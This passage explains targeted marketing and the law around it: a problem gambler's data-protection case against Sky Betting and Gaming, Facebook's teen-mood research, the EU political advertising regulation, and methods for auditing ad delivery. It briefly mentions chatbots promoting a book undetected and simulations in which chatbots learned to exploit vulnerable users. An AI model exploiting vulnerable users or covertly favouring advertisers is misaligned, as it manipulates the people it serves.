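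Users cannot check the promise about ordinary answers by reading those answers, since few people noticed even when a chatbot was promoting a book. Researchers could ask the same shopping questions from many accounts, some with adverts and some without, and compare how often the answers favour advertisers. This would miss a bias built into the model for everyone. Detecting that would require comparing answers from before and after a company started to advertise, or inspecting the model's instructions.

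## Marketing aimed at a problem gambler

The people choosing e-books had none of their own money at stake. A British gambler, known in court as RTM to protect his identity, reportedly lost more than £45,000 over ten years. He sued the companies behind Sky Betting and Gaming (SBG), an online bookmaker and casino, arguing that SBG had used records of his behaviour to send him marketing that fed his compulsion. His claim covered events between 2017 and early 2019, by which time he had overcome his problem. The High Court ruled in his favour in January 2025. Three Court of Appeal judges overturned that ruling on 21 April 2026 in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), and the case is still going on.

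### What the company did with his bets

RTM learned about his profile by asking gambling operators and other firms for copies of his data, and SBG had to disclose much more during the lawsuit. According to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, SBG assigned each customer about 500 behavioural data points and updated them continuously. Outside firms supplied more data points, including 19,000 from Iovation. Such counts are a poor guide to influence, as Cambridge Analytica's boast of 5,000 data points per voter showed, and how SBG's marketing team used the data matters more.

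The team sorted customers into groups and built propensity models, which estimate how likely someone is to do a particular thing. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling* describes three among them. One predicted which customers who bet on sport before matches would also bet during them, so that the team could encourage the most likely ones. Another predicted which bingo players would try side games, and a third flagged "abnormally high activity customers" for better offers. Customers' responses to the marketing then went back into the modelling.

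SBG classed RTM as a "high-value" customer. It sent him bonuses, offers to try new products and reminders of how much he could have won. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) records his allegation that the emails averaged two a day.

The company also had a system for stopping marketing to people at high risk of harm, but it never flagged him. The High Court found that the system's financial triggers were too high for a man of his modest means to reach, even when he was spending everything he could get. Suppose a company stops marketing to anyone who loses £5,000 in a month. Someone who earns £2,000 a month could lose all of it, plus another £1,000 in borrowed money, and still be £2,000 below the limit.

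SBG's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be those most at risk. The case resembles the simulations in which chatbots learned to exploit vulnerable users. A model that selects customers who bet heavily and respond to offers can direct offers at addicted people without identifying them as addicted.

Much of the press coverage described the profile as the product of cookies. The Court of Appeal found no evidence for this in the marketing RTM complained about, which consisted of emails, phone calls and offers on SBG's own sites. SBG built its customer profiles mainly from their transactions, and used cookie data for adverts on other websites and social media. Blocking cookies would therefore have done little to protect him. (SBG did have a separate problem with cookies. The ICO reprimanded it in 2024 for sharing data with advertising firms without consent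 in early 2023, but found no evidence that it had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.)

### How he gave his consent

British law requires a person's consent for most advertising cookies and marketing emails. It defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear action. The company has to prove that it obtained consent.

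When RTM activated his account in April 2017, he clicked "accept and close" on a banner stating that by using the site he agreed to cookies. SBG later admitted that this method was inadequate. SBG's records showed that he opted in to direct marketing on 26 July, and he first received it on 28 July. He did not remember opting in.

In spring 2018, before stricter data protection rules took effect, SBG asked all its customers to consent again. They had to scroll through new terms and tick two boxes, then do the same for a privacy notice. According to SBG's records, RTM ticked all four boxes on 6 April and chose to "continue with my current preferences" for marketing. He testified that he had not read the notice, and that if he ticked anything, it was to make the material go away.

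### Why the High Court found the consent ineffective

The High Court judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, identified three aspects of consent: what the person actually understood and wanted, whether they freely chose how much to understand, and what evidence the company could produce. Under the second, someone who could easily read a privacy notice but decides to skip it has made a free choice, and the law can hold them to the result.

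She accepted that the 2018 process was good enough for SBG to assume that most customers who ticked the boxes had made a real choice. But RTM had shown that he was an exception. He had clicked without thinking about his data, and she found that his compulsion to gamble had impaired that choice. For him, agreeing to marketing was an obstacle to the next bet. She concluded that his consent was not free enough to be valid, though she said this was possibly "a fine balance", and she confined the decision to his circumstances in that period.

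SBG responded that it fundamentally disagreed, and that it had made significant changes to its controls over the previous six years.

### Why the Court of Appeal disagreed

Lord Justice Warby, who wrote the appeal judgment, held that consent depends on what a person outwardly does and the circumstances in which they do it, and that their private state of mind is irrelevant. The law defines consent as an "indication" of wishes, which is an act. Whether that act is "informed" depends on what the company told the person, not on what they took in. Whether it is "freely given" depends on matters such as deception, pressure or a structural imbalance of power, like that between an employer and its staff.

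Warby also thought the High Court's test was unworkable. However carefully a company designed its forms, some customers would have a compulsion it could not know about, and it would break the law each time it emailed them. The same would apply to a shop selling alcohol, or if a blackmailer had forced a customer to tick the box. Collins Rice had accepted that RTM had the legal capacity to decide and that he wanted the marketing, perhaps even craved it. The law usually holds capable adults to unwise decisions, and Warby could find no way to measure how impaired a decision was and no threshold at which it stopped counting.

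As a compromise, SBG and the ICO, which took part in the appeal, had argued that consent might fail if the company knew, or ought to have known, that a customer was a problem gambler. The judges rejected this, so on that point they went further than the bookmaker had asked. Warby objected that a court would then have to examine both the customer's and the company's state of mind, and that the company might have to prove it had not known something.

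The appeal judges have the better reading of the definition, which does describe an act. But their reading makes consent a very weak protection against compulsion, because the people the marketing is most likely to hurt are also the most likely to tick any box required to place a bet.

### Other ways to bring the claim

Warby suggested that the law could protect vulnerable gamblers in other ways. If a customer tells a company about a condition that casts real doubt on their ability to choose freely, ticking a box might no longer count as "unambiguous" consent. Data protection law also requires companies to use data fairly, and a company might breach that duty if it knew or should have known that a customer's ability to choose was compromised. A court could then consider whether the company had broken the Gambling Commission's codes for protecting vulnerable people. These remarks do not bind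 later courts, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) thinks they may have opened a line of argument that organisations should watch.

Fairness is the more promising argument, because it concerns the company's conduct and does not depend on the customer speaking up. The question would then be what SBG should have seen in its own records. It had a detailed history of RTM's betting, and a model that could identify him as valuable might also have been able to identify that he was in trouble, but a list of bets does not show what someone can afford. SBG has accepted that its commercial interests could not justify marketing to someone it had grounds to know was a problem gambler, but the High Court did not find that it had such grounds.

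The appeal judges set aside the ruling against SBG and held that the case must return to the High Court. RTM's claims that SBG used his data unfairly, collected too much of it and kept it too long are still undecided. The judges asked for further argument about who should decide whether his consent passes the objective test.

RTM then went to the UK Supreme Court, which on 28 September 2026 gave him permission to appeal on some of his points. The court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) lists the three issues he raised. The main one is whether consent has any subjective element, and the other two concern how the Court of Appeal handled the case.

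Neither version of consent settles whether SBG manipulated him, because that depends on how the messages worked, not on whether he had permitted SBG to use his data and send them. On the hidden-influence view, the strongest evidence of manipulation is that RTM was astounded to learn that SBG had been using his own behaviour to market to him. On Noggle's later account, as with the labelled beer advert, the secrecy would not matter if the offers worked through RTM's craving.

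### Whether the marketing increased his losses

No court has yet decided how much of RTM's gambling the marketing caused. After he won in 2025, 5 Essex Chambers' *Consent, gambling addiction, and the importance of the individual facts* (2025) warned that he might not recover substantial losses, because causation is often hard to prove in gambling claims.

Suppose he would have lost £6,000 over the two years with no marketing, £8,500 with the same offers every customer received, and £9,000 with offers based on his profile. The marketing would then have cost him £3,000, of which £500 was due to personalisation. The distinction could affect his compensation, since a court might find the profiling unlawful but not the emails, or the reverse.

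SBG's records alone could not supply these figures. Bookmakers send more offers to people who bet more, so the customers who receive the most marketing would tend to have the largest losses even if the marketing had no effect.

In a randomised trial, researchers at Central Queensland University had some Australian bettors opt out of direct marketing from betting companies, while others continued to receive it. Those who opted out placed fewer bets, spent less and reported less harm. This is better evidence that direct marketing increases gambling than anything in RTM's case. However, the bettors knew whether they had opted out, which may have made some of them more careful. The trial also compared marketing with no marketing, so it cannot show how much personalisation added to the effect.

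### Teenagers' moods

People can be vulnerable because of a passing mood as well as a compulsion. The document on teenagers' moods that leaked from Facebook in 2017 covered 6.4 million young people in Australia and New Zealand. The company's Australian staff had prepared it for a bank. Facebook replied that the data was anonymous and aggregated and that it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state. It also admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review.

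Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, later disputed this account. In her memoir *Careless People* (2025) and in testimony to the US Senate that April, she said the company was willing to help advertisers reach teenagers when they felt low. One of her examples was showing a beauty advert to a girl who had just deleted a selfie. Meta rejected her allegations. Her testimony is evidence about what the company was prepared to do, but neither it nor the leaked document includes data on whether such adverts sold more or left teenagers feeling worse.

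Meta has since restricted the data that advertisers can use to reach under-18s. It limited them to age, gender and location in 2021, then removed gender in 2023. This makes it much harder for advertisers to deliberately target a teenager's mood through Meta's advertising tools. The restrictions do not affect how Meta ranks ordinary posts, and that ranking can also respond to what an unhappy teenager lingers over.

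### What an average can hide

Imagine a betting company with 10,000 customers. Its personalised offers have no effect on 99% of them but cause the other 1% to lose an extra £2,000 each. Those 100 people lose an extra £200,000 between them, an average of £20 across all customers. The company would make the same income if every customer lost an extra £20, so a system that maximises income would not select for that outcome, even though it would do much less harm.

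An ordinary experiment would probably miss the harm. Suppose customers' losses have a standard deviation of £1,000. A trial with 1,000 people in each group would measure the average effect to within about £90, so an effect of £20 would be too small to detect. The trial would need nearly 20,000 people in each group just to distinguish an estimate of £20 from zero. With 100 in each, there would be on average about one vulnerable person per group, and a 37% chance of having none in the group that received the offers.

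Researchers could detect the harm far more easily if they recruited only customers with signs of a gambling problem. With 100 in each group, they could detect a £2,000 effect even if these customers' losses varied three times as much as everyone else's. It would be wrong to start sending offers to such people for an experiment, but a company that already markets to them could stop sending offers to a randomly chosen half and compare the two groups' losses. The company already has the records it would need.

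The null results for political adverts do not carry over to cases like this. A political advert can change at most one vote per person in an election, whereas a gambler can lose money every night. A small group of gamblers can therefore suffer very large losses while the average barely changes. If one person in a hundred loses £2,000, the mean loss is £20, the same as if all hundred had lost £20 each, but only the £2,000 loss is likely to cost someone their rent.

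## The EU law on targeted political advertising

Since 10 October 2025, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) has required separate consent before anyone uses personal data to target political adverts online, and it forbids some kinds of targeting even with consent. These rules require more than the few ticks on a form that SBG relied on when it used RTM's betting records to market to him. The law's first large effect, which lawmakers had not intended, was that Meta and Google stopped carrying any political adverts in the EU.

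### What counts as a political advert

The law applies to print and television as well as the internet. It covers any message by or for a political actor, such as a party, candidate or minister, unless the message is purely private or commercial. It also covers messages from anyone else that are "liable and designed" to influence a vote, a law or a regulation, at any level from the EU to a town council. A charity's paid campaign for stricter pesticide rules would count, and so might a clothing company's advert supporting those rules. The law excludes news coverage, opinions that people express in a personal capacity and official information about how to vote.

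Each advert must carry a label that identifies it as political and names its sponsor, whoever controls the sponsor, and the election or law it concerns. The label must also disclose any targeting and show where to find a fuller transparency notice. The notice gives the amount spent, who paid, whether the money was public or private and whether it came from inside the EU. It also gives the dates the advert runs, a way to complain and, where feasible, the number of views. For a targeted advert, people must also be able to find out which groups it was aimed at, what kinds of data the targeting used and whether it involved an AI system.

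A notice can be short. Social Europe's *Transparency Notice* states that the centre-left group in the European Parliament paid €14,800 of public money for eight months of untargeted adverts on the online magazine's website and in its newsletters.

### Conditions on targeting

Political ads can be targeted online with personal data only under three conditions. First, whoever controls the data must have collected it from the person concerned, which rules out data bought from a broker. Second, that person must have explicitly consented to its use specifically for political advertising. Third, the targeting must not involve profiling with sensitive data, a legal category that includes political opinions, religion, ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. The ban on such profiling applies even if the person consents, and it also covers sensitive traits inferred from ordinary data. A platform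 that used people's browsing to sort them into likely conservatives and likely socialists would break the ban even if its guesses were wrong.

A separate rule protects minors. Nobody may use a person's data to target political adverts if they know the person is at least a year below the voting age.

These rules apply to a platform's delivery software as well as to the advertiser's choices, so a campaign can't avoid them by leaving the selection to the platform. They also cover using data to exclude people. A lookalike audience based on a party's supporters would very probably be illegal, since its purpose is to find people with similar politics. Parties can still send newsletters to their members and subscribers without meeting these conditions, provided they don't use personal data to choose who gets which message.

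### One party's advert

Suppose a green party wants to advertise cheaper bus fares to young people in one city, three weeks before a local election. The voting age is 18. The party buys space on a social network and declares that the advert is political. Because the election is less than three months away, it must also declare that it is based in the EU and that nobody outside the EU controls it. The network then adds the label and the notice.

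The party could place the advert beside every article about buses on a local news site without asking readers for consent, because this uses no data about them. On the social network, the party wants to reach people aged 18 to 25 who travel by bus. The network can use the age people gave when they signed up, if they have separately agreed to this for political adverts. It can't use a broker's list of people who bought bus tickets. It also can't pick out people who follow environmental campaigns, because that would reveal their politics. The network must leave out anyone it knows to be 16 or younger. People who refuse consent must still be able to use an equivalent service without political adverts.

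Suppose the party gives up targeting and asks the network to show the advert to every adult in the city. The network's predictions of who will click also rely on personal data, so using them requires the same consent. For anyone who hasn't given it, the network would have to deliver the advert without its usual prediction system or not show it at all. The law therefore conflicts with the way Meta sells all its advertising, even when a campaign does no targeting of its own.

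A sponsor that breaks the transparency rules can be fined up to 6% of its annual income or budget, so a party with a budget of €10 million could be fined €600,000. For a platform, the limit can be 6% of its worldwide turnover. Data protection authorities enforce the targeting conditions and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law sets no minimum fines, so penalties may differ between countries.

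### Why Meta and Google left

Google announced its withdrawal in November 2024 and stopped carrying political adverts in the EU on 22 September 2025. Meta followed on 6 October, four days before most of the law took effect. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta complained of "an untenable level of complexity and legal uncertainty". It argued that the limits on targeting and delivery would make adverts less relevant to viewers, and that regulators might still reject a redesign that made its product worse for advertisers and users. Politicians can still post for free, but they cannot pay Meta to show those posts to more people.

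Google objected mainly to the definition of political advertising, which it considered too broad to apply reliably to huge numbers of adverts. According to Pulse-Z, it also said that no reliable central database listed all the elections in the 27 member states. In *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Bressanelli and Bernardi (2026) report that civil society groups share the concern about the definition. But they also note doubts about whether a company as large as Google really could not do the work.

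The companies may have had a simpler, financial reason to withdraw. According to Bressanelli and Bernardi, parties across all 27 countries spent only about €9 million on Facebook and Instagram adverts for the 2024 European elections. Meta would therefore lose little revenue by leaving, and it would avoid the risk of an enormous fine. Google's withdrawal also affected news publishers, because many of them sell advertising space through its software. NewsBrands Ireland reported that Google blocks most political adverts there too.

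The platforms enforced their bans poorly. *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a report by the European civil rights group Liberties, describes three new Facebook pages that looked like lifestyle or local news outlets and promoted videos of Hungary's justice minister, Bence Tuzson, who was standing for parliament. The pages ran 1,257 paid adverts in under four months, and Meta classified 45 of them as political. Another page, "Not Our War", aimed AI-generated videos about war at five towns and villages in Tuzson's constituency. Meta had removed 15 of the page's 129 adverts by mid-February 2026, reportedly because of violent images rather than political content.

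Hungary also had nobody to enforce the law. When a media watchdog asked which authority was responsible, Tuzson's justice ministry replied that it had no data on the matter.

### Did the withdrawal help the far right?

Who Targets Me, a group that tracks political advertising, argues in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) that the law backfired. It points out that German parties and other political groups spent about €14 million on online adverts in roughly three months before the February 2025 federal election. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) accounted for 2.75% of political spending on the major platforms, or about €385,000 if that share applies to the whole sum. The Greens spent around ten times as much as the AfD, and the centre-right CDU and centre-left SPD about five times as much each. The withdrawal therefore took a tool away from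 the AfD's rivals, while the unpaid posts and ranked feeds on which the AfD relies did not change.

On 6 September 2026 the AfD won 43.8% of the vote in the eastern German state of Saxony-Anhalt, more than double its share in 2021. Who Targets Me accepts that online adverts did not decide the election but thinks their disappearance "probably helped shape the result".

The adverts disappeared for everyone at once, so there is no control group. But the timing allows a partial test, because the pollster Infratest dimap surveyed Saxony-Anhalt before the platforms withdrew. Brussels Signal's *Germany's AfD soars in regional poll* (2025) gives the figures for September 2025, Newswav's *Poll* gives those from a survey published by June 2026, and *AfD wins state election in Saxony-Anhalt* gives the preliminary election results.

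| | 2021 result | Poll, September 2025 | Poll, by June 2026 | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfD | 20.8% | 39% | 41% | 43.8% |
| CDU | 37.1% | 27% | 26% | 17.2% |
| SPD | 8.4% | 7% | 7% | 9.3% |
| Greens | 5.9% | 3% | under 5% | 8.9% |

Nearly four-fifths of the AfD's rise since 2021 had happened before the adverts stopped. The collapse of the CDU's vote in the last months fits Who Targets Me's argument, but the Greens' result does not. They had spent the most on adverts, so by that argument they should have suffered most, yet they nearly tripled their September 2025 poll figure. This does not refute the argument, because the Greens might have done better still with adverts, and polls can be wrong by a few points.

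The missing adverts were also probably too few to matter much. Germany has about 60 million eligible voters and Saxony-Anhalt has 1.7 million, so the state's share of the €14 million would be about €400,000. The upper limit of the main estimate from the 2020 removal experiment is 30 net votes per $1,000. At that rate, spending the whole €400,000 on adverts against the AfD would have cut its 26.6-point lead over the CDU by about one percentage point. American figures may not apply in Germany, but this effect is far smaller than the lead.

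Other explanations are easy to find. Chatham House's *The AfD's victory in Saxony-Anhalt marks a turning point for Germany* (2026) credits a highly successful campaign by the AfD's candidate, Ulrich Siegmund. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Analysis of the state election in Saxony-Anhalt on 6 September 2026* (2026) points to voters' views of leading politicians, the parties' competence and the issues. Who Targets Me had itself written in *Meta and Google's Ad Ban Upends Political Campaigning in Europe* (2025) that people had mostly been wrong to credit Facebook adverts with "magical powers of persuasion".

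Hungary is a counterexample, because Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, lost heavily to TISZA, a new opposition party, in April 2026. Euronews' *The democracy paradox* (2025) had warned that the withdrawal might help governments like Orbán's, which controlled much of the traditional media. But Fidesz had also dominated online advertising. In the first nine months of 2025, Fidesz and its allies, including government bodies and friendly media, accounted for €9.2 million of the €10.6 million spent on political adverts in Hungary, according to Political Capital's *The government dominated social media advertising in Hungary again in 2025*.

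The Hungarian result doesn't show that the withdrawal changed votes either. Political Capital's *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail* concludes that the withdrawal made the online contest more even, but gives many other reasons for Fidesz's defeat, such as corruption, falling living standards and a credible challenger. In June 2025, when the adverts were still running, more Hungarians already expected TISZA to win than expected Fidesz to. In both countries, the withdrawal took the most from the biggest buyers of adverts, which were the political centre in Germany and a nationalist government in Hungary.

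A better test would cover many elections. If losing adverts reduces a party's vote, the parties that had relied on them most should fall further below their earlier polls than other parties, and further than similar parties in countries where Meta still sells political adverts.

### The case for limiting targeting

Who Targets Me would keep the transparency rules and drop the targeting limits, which it blames for driving the platforms away. Lawmakers defended the limits in the law's preamble. They argued that campaigns can use personal data to find voters' weaknesses and reach them when they are most receptive. They also feared that targeting fragments public debate, because each group hears a different message.

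The first argument is weaker. A campaign could try this, but experiments have found only small gains from tailoring political messages, so the preamble's reference to "the manipulation of the electorate" goes beyond the evidence.

The concern about fragmentation doesn't depend on how persuasive the adverts are. Suppose a party promises landlords that it will abolish rent controls and promises tenants that it will extend them. Making both promises is dishonest even if they win no votes, and rivals can't challenge the contradiction if they see only one of them. A public archive would also help, but only if someone found both adverts before polling day.

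The ban on sensitive profiling has a stronger basis, because people may reasonably object to a company guessing their religion or politics for a campaign, whether or not the campaign sways them. The ban also covers targeting minority voters with adverts telling them not to vote, although a foreign operation that hides its identity is unlikely to ask for their consent or obey the rest of the law.

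The same ban restricts campaigns that most people would consider harmless. Bloomberg's *Dutch Far Right Gets Unexpected Boost From AI, Political Ad Ban* (2025) describes how Denk, a Dutch party that mostly represents minority communities, used Facebook to reach people interested in Arabic pop music, Turkish television dramas and couscous. Meta's withdrawal ended this a few weeks before a national election. The law would probably have forbidden this targeting even if Meta had stayed, because these interests stand in for ethnic origin. Losing a cheap way to find its voters hurts a small party with little money.

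Supporters of the law can point to Hungary, where journalists at the fact-checking site Lakmusz think the shutdown did more good than harm because it disrupted Fidesz's propaganda (UTS, 2026). However, that benefit came from the loss of nearly all political adverts, not from limits on how campaigns targeted them. Those limits are the law's central idea, but they remain untested on the platforms of the two largest sellers, which stopped selling political adverts before the rules applied.

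### Romania and the limits of rules for adverts

The law assumes that sponsors buy adverts and declare them. Romania's 2024 presidential election showed how much promotion can happen in other ways. Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate who declared no campaign spending, unexpectedly won the first round in November after attention to him surged on TikTok, which does not sell political adverts. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December. Declassified intelligence documents had described coordinated accounts and influencers who promoted him without labelling their posts as election material. The documents did not establish how many votes this won him.

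The new law was not yet fully in force, and it would have covered only part of what happened. If someone pays an influencer to promote a candidate, the post is a political advert and needs a label, even if the platform earns nothing from it. Payment includes benefits such as free travel. Liberties cites a Hungarian news report that pro-government influencers travelled with Orbán to an EU summit in December 2025 and then posted in line with the government's message. But a regulator has to learn of such an arrangement before it can act, and the platform has no invoice because it didn't sell the post. The influencer and the sponsor may both prefer to keep quiet.

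Liberties goes further and says that influencers would not have to submit paid posts to the EU's planned archive because they are small businesses. This looks like a misreading, since the law exempts small businesses from annual reports on their political advertising income but not from the archive rule. Finding the payments to influencers is a harder problem.

The law does not apply to a post that nobody paid for, however many people the platform's recommender system shows it to. For example, a network of fake accounts could like and share an unpaid video until the software treated it as popular and spread it to millions of people. Yet the experiment on X found that a ranked feed can shift political opinions, while removing political adverts in 2020 had no detectable effect. The EU has therefore put its strictest targeting rules on the channel with the weaker evidence of influence. Its broader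 law on digital services does require large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, including those from their recommender systems.

### An archive with a voluntary start

The law also requires a single public archive, the European repository, for every online political advert in the EU. Large platforms must add each advert as soon as they publish it, other online publishers have 72 hours, and the adverts stay available for seven years after they last ran. If the repository had existed in 2025, less would have been lost when Google removed its own archive of seven years of European political adverts.

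A pilot version of the EU's repository of political adverts opened on 12 October 2026, a year after the law took full effect. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that publishers can use it voluntarily for now. They will have to submit adverts only when the full version opens, and the European Commission had not set a date for that. Even then, the repository will be of limited use if the largest sellers of adverts claim to have no political ones. Liberties therefore wants it to include political adverts that appear despite the platforms' bans, as do Bressanelli and Bernardi. This would let researchers see how well the bans work, although someone would still have to recognise the adverts as political.

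On 4 November the EU's commissioner for democracy, Michael McGrath, was due to meet companies and other groups affected by the law. The European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026) lists the meeting's aims as reviewing early experience and making the law clearer and easier to follow. A clearer definition would remove one of Google's objections, but not Meta's objection to the targeting conditions. Those conditions are part of the law itself, so changing them would require new legislation.

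### Britain and the United States

A law without the consent rule might look like the one Who Targets Me proposes for Britain in *Better regulation for digital political advertising in the UK* (2026). The group suggests that advertisers verify their identity, disclose their funding and report their spending and targeting almost immediately. It would also cap a party's digital advertising at a third of its regulated campaign spending or £1 million, whichever is higher, but never more than half of that spending. A party spending £15 million could put £5 million into online adverts, and one spending £1.5 million could use £750,000. The caps would have limited a dominant advertiser like Fidesz, which consent rules alone would not do, but they would not stop a campaign from using sensitive data.

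In the United States, Meta still sells political adverts under its own rules. Advertisers must prove who they are and where they live, and each advert shows who paid for it and goes into a public archive with information about its cost and targeting. Hungarians who saw the videos from "Not Our War", by contrast, could not find out who ran the page. Meta's American rules are largely voluntary, though, so it could weaken them at any time.

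## Ad libraries, audits and data access

An advert's entry in a public archive can show who paid for it and how many people saw it, but not whether it changed anyone's behaviour. Researchers who want to know more can buy test adverts, set up test accounts, collect volunteers' feeds or ask the platform for its own data.

### What an ad library records

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to keep a public library of all their adverts, not only political ones. The text published by the Council of the European Union requires each entry to give the advert's content, its sponsor, who paid for it, when it ran, how many people it reached and the main criteria the advertiser used to include or exclude people. Entries must stay up until a year after the advert last ran.

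The Austrian research institute ÖIAT tested four of these libraries in spring 2026 and found that none fully complied with the law (*Stress Testing Advertising Repositories*, 2026).

| | Search by topic | Targeting shown | Reach shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Age, gender, location | Exact, split by age, gender and location |
| TikTok | Yes, but unreliable | Age, gender, country, occasionally interests or activity | Broad ranges |
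| Google | No, only by advertiser or web address | Only the broad types of criteria used | Broad ranges |
| Snapchat | No, only by the advertiser's exact username | Age and gender | Exact |

When ÖIAT looked up adverts that had appeared in Snapchat's feed, it could not find most of them in the library. On all four platforms, advertisers type in the payer's name themselves, and many can do so without proving who they are.

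Even a complete entry omits important information about who saw an advert and why. Suppose a betting company asks Meta to show an advert to all adults in Austria, and Meta's software delivers it mostly to people who resemble the company's best customers. The library would list the target audience as Austrian adults and might show that 40,000 people saw the advert. It would not show that 2,000 of them had a gambling problem, or that the software was more likely to show the advert to them than to other adults.

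When a platform removes an advert for breaking the law or the platform's own rules, the library must give the reasons for the removal instead of the advert's content and sponsor. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal commentary, describes the DSA libraries as an improvement on earlier ones partly because they reveal how platforms moderate adverts. But this rule also prevents researchers from using the library to study the adverts most likely to have done harm.

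### Buying adverts to see who gets them

Anyone with an advertising account can test a platform's delivery software. When Ali and colleagues advertised real jobs on Facebook to the same target audience, the people who saw their adverts were 90% male for lumber work, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for taxi jobs. The budget also affected who saw an advert. Identical adverts reached an audience that was over 55% male on a very low budget and under 45% male on a high one, probably because low bids lost the auctions to show adverts to women.

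Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, then spent about $13,700 on political adverts. Facebook does not tell advertisers which party their viewers support, but it reports where viewers live. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's public voter records to upload lists of Democrats from one part of the state and Republicans from the other, so that a viewer's location revealed their party. They also ran every advert with the two areas swapped, in case people in one area used Facebook more. If Democrats made up 65% of viewers in the first arrangement and 55% in the second, for example, averaging the two would give 60% and roughly cancel out the difference between the areas.

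Researchers ran three adverts on Facebook with the same target audience, budget and timing. The advert for Bernie Sanders, then seeking the Democratic nomination, reached an audience that was about 69% Democratic, compared with 47% for a neutral advert that encouraged people to vote and 39% for one for Donald Trump. There was no clear difference when the researchers targeted people who had donated to campaigns, perhaps because Facebook knew too little about them.

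Reaching people with opposing political views also cost more. On the first day of another test, aimed at conservatives, the Sanders advert reached 4,772 people at $15.39 per thousand views, while the Trump advert reached 7,588 at $10.98.

To rule out viewers' reactions as the cause of these gaps, the researchers made three adverts that looked identical to users, with an American flag and a call to register to vote. When Facebook's software checked each advert's link, the researchers' server sent it a page from Trump's website, Sanders's website or a neutral site, depending on the advert. Users who clicked always reached the same neutral site. Facebook still delivered the adverts according to the politics of the hidden pages, and the "Sanders" version cost 1.5 times as much as the "Trump" version to reach the same number of people in a broad conservative audience. As with the transparent pictures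 in the earlier study, Facebook's software was choosing whom to show the adverts to based on content that viewers could not see.

This may help explain why, in the 2020 removal experiment, most of the presidential adverts people saw favoured their own party. But Ali and colleagues could measure only their own adverts, most of which had small budgets, and the skew tended to be weaker with larger audiences. Their method can show that a message reached mostly Democrats, but not whether it persuaded any of them.

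### Checking a company's repairs

Test adverts can also show whether a promised fix works. In 2022 Meta settled a US government lawsuit over discrimination in housing adverts by agreeing to correct their delivery. The settlement defines "variance" as the difference between a group's share of an advert's views and its share of all advert views among the target audience. If women receive 50% of that audience's advert views but only 40% of the views of a housing advert, the variance is 10%. Meta must keep the variance by gender to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 views.

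Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that this target is based on the number of views rather than the number of people reached. Suppose men see an advert for a flat 600 times and women see it 400 times. Meta could equalise the shares by showing it another 200 times to the same women, without reaching any more women.

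The settlement also requires an outside reviewer, which Meta pays. The reviewer checks Meta's calculations using summary figures that Meta supplies every four months, but it has no access to Meta's internal data and runs no test adverts, so it can do little to verify the figures. Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical adverts, one with Meta's correction and one without. The correction reduced the variance but raised the cost of reaching each person. The reviewer could not have found this because Meta gives it no information about costs.

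### Test accounts and volunteers

Researchers can use a test advert to find out who receives one message. To see everything that one type of person receives, they can create accounts that imitate such a person. For *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) ran three pairs of TikTok accounts for ten days. One account in each pair posed as a minor and the other as an adult with the same interests. The researchers collected 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained some form of advertising.

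The DSA bans platforms from showing adverts based on profiling to users they know to be minors, and TikTok appeared to comply, as the paid adverts it showed minors matched their interests no more than chance would predict. However, the law does not count a promotional video as an advert if a brand or influencer posts it without paying TikTok to promote it. These videos did match the minors' interests, and the association was five to eight times stronger than for paid adverts shown to adults. It was strongest for videos with no advertising label, which are also missing from the ad library.

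Three pairs of accounts are too few to give a reliable figure for all of TikTok's teenagers, and AI models classified which videos were adverts. Fake accounts also have no friends, no years of history and no money to lose. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, used similar accounts for its *Behavioural audit of services with advertisement functionality*, but to study fraudulent adverts and how platforms handle them.

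Volunteers can show researchers what real people see. Browser extensions, like those used to study suppression adverts and X's feed, record posts as they appear, but they usually miss what people see in phone apps. With data donation, people ask a platform for a copy of their own data and pass it on to researchers. RTM made the same kind of request to learn about his betting profile. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) cites an audit of TikTok that used data donation. Donated files can cover years of activity on a phone, but they contain only what the company chooses or is obliged to disclose, and people who volunteer may differ from those most at risk.

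None of these methods lets researchers change a large platform's own software. In *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues note that platforms constantly run experiments on their users, usually without disclosing them, while only a few selected academics get to take part. They suggest working on open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build and test their own feeds. Researchers then don't need permission, but an effect on Bluesky's users may not hold for Instagram's.

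### What the Digital Services Act adds

The DSA gives regulators and researchers some rights to examine the largest platforms. Under Article 34, a platform must assess, at least once a year, the risks its service creates, including risks to elections, children, mental health and fundamental rights. It must consider how its recommender and advertising systems contribute to these risks, and then take reasonable steps to reduce them. Article 37 requires a yearly audit by an independent firm, at the platform's expense. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is not "positive", the platform has a month to set out how it will respond.

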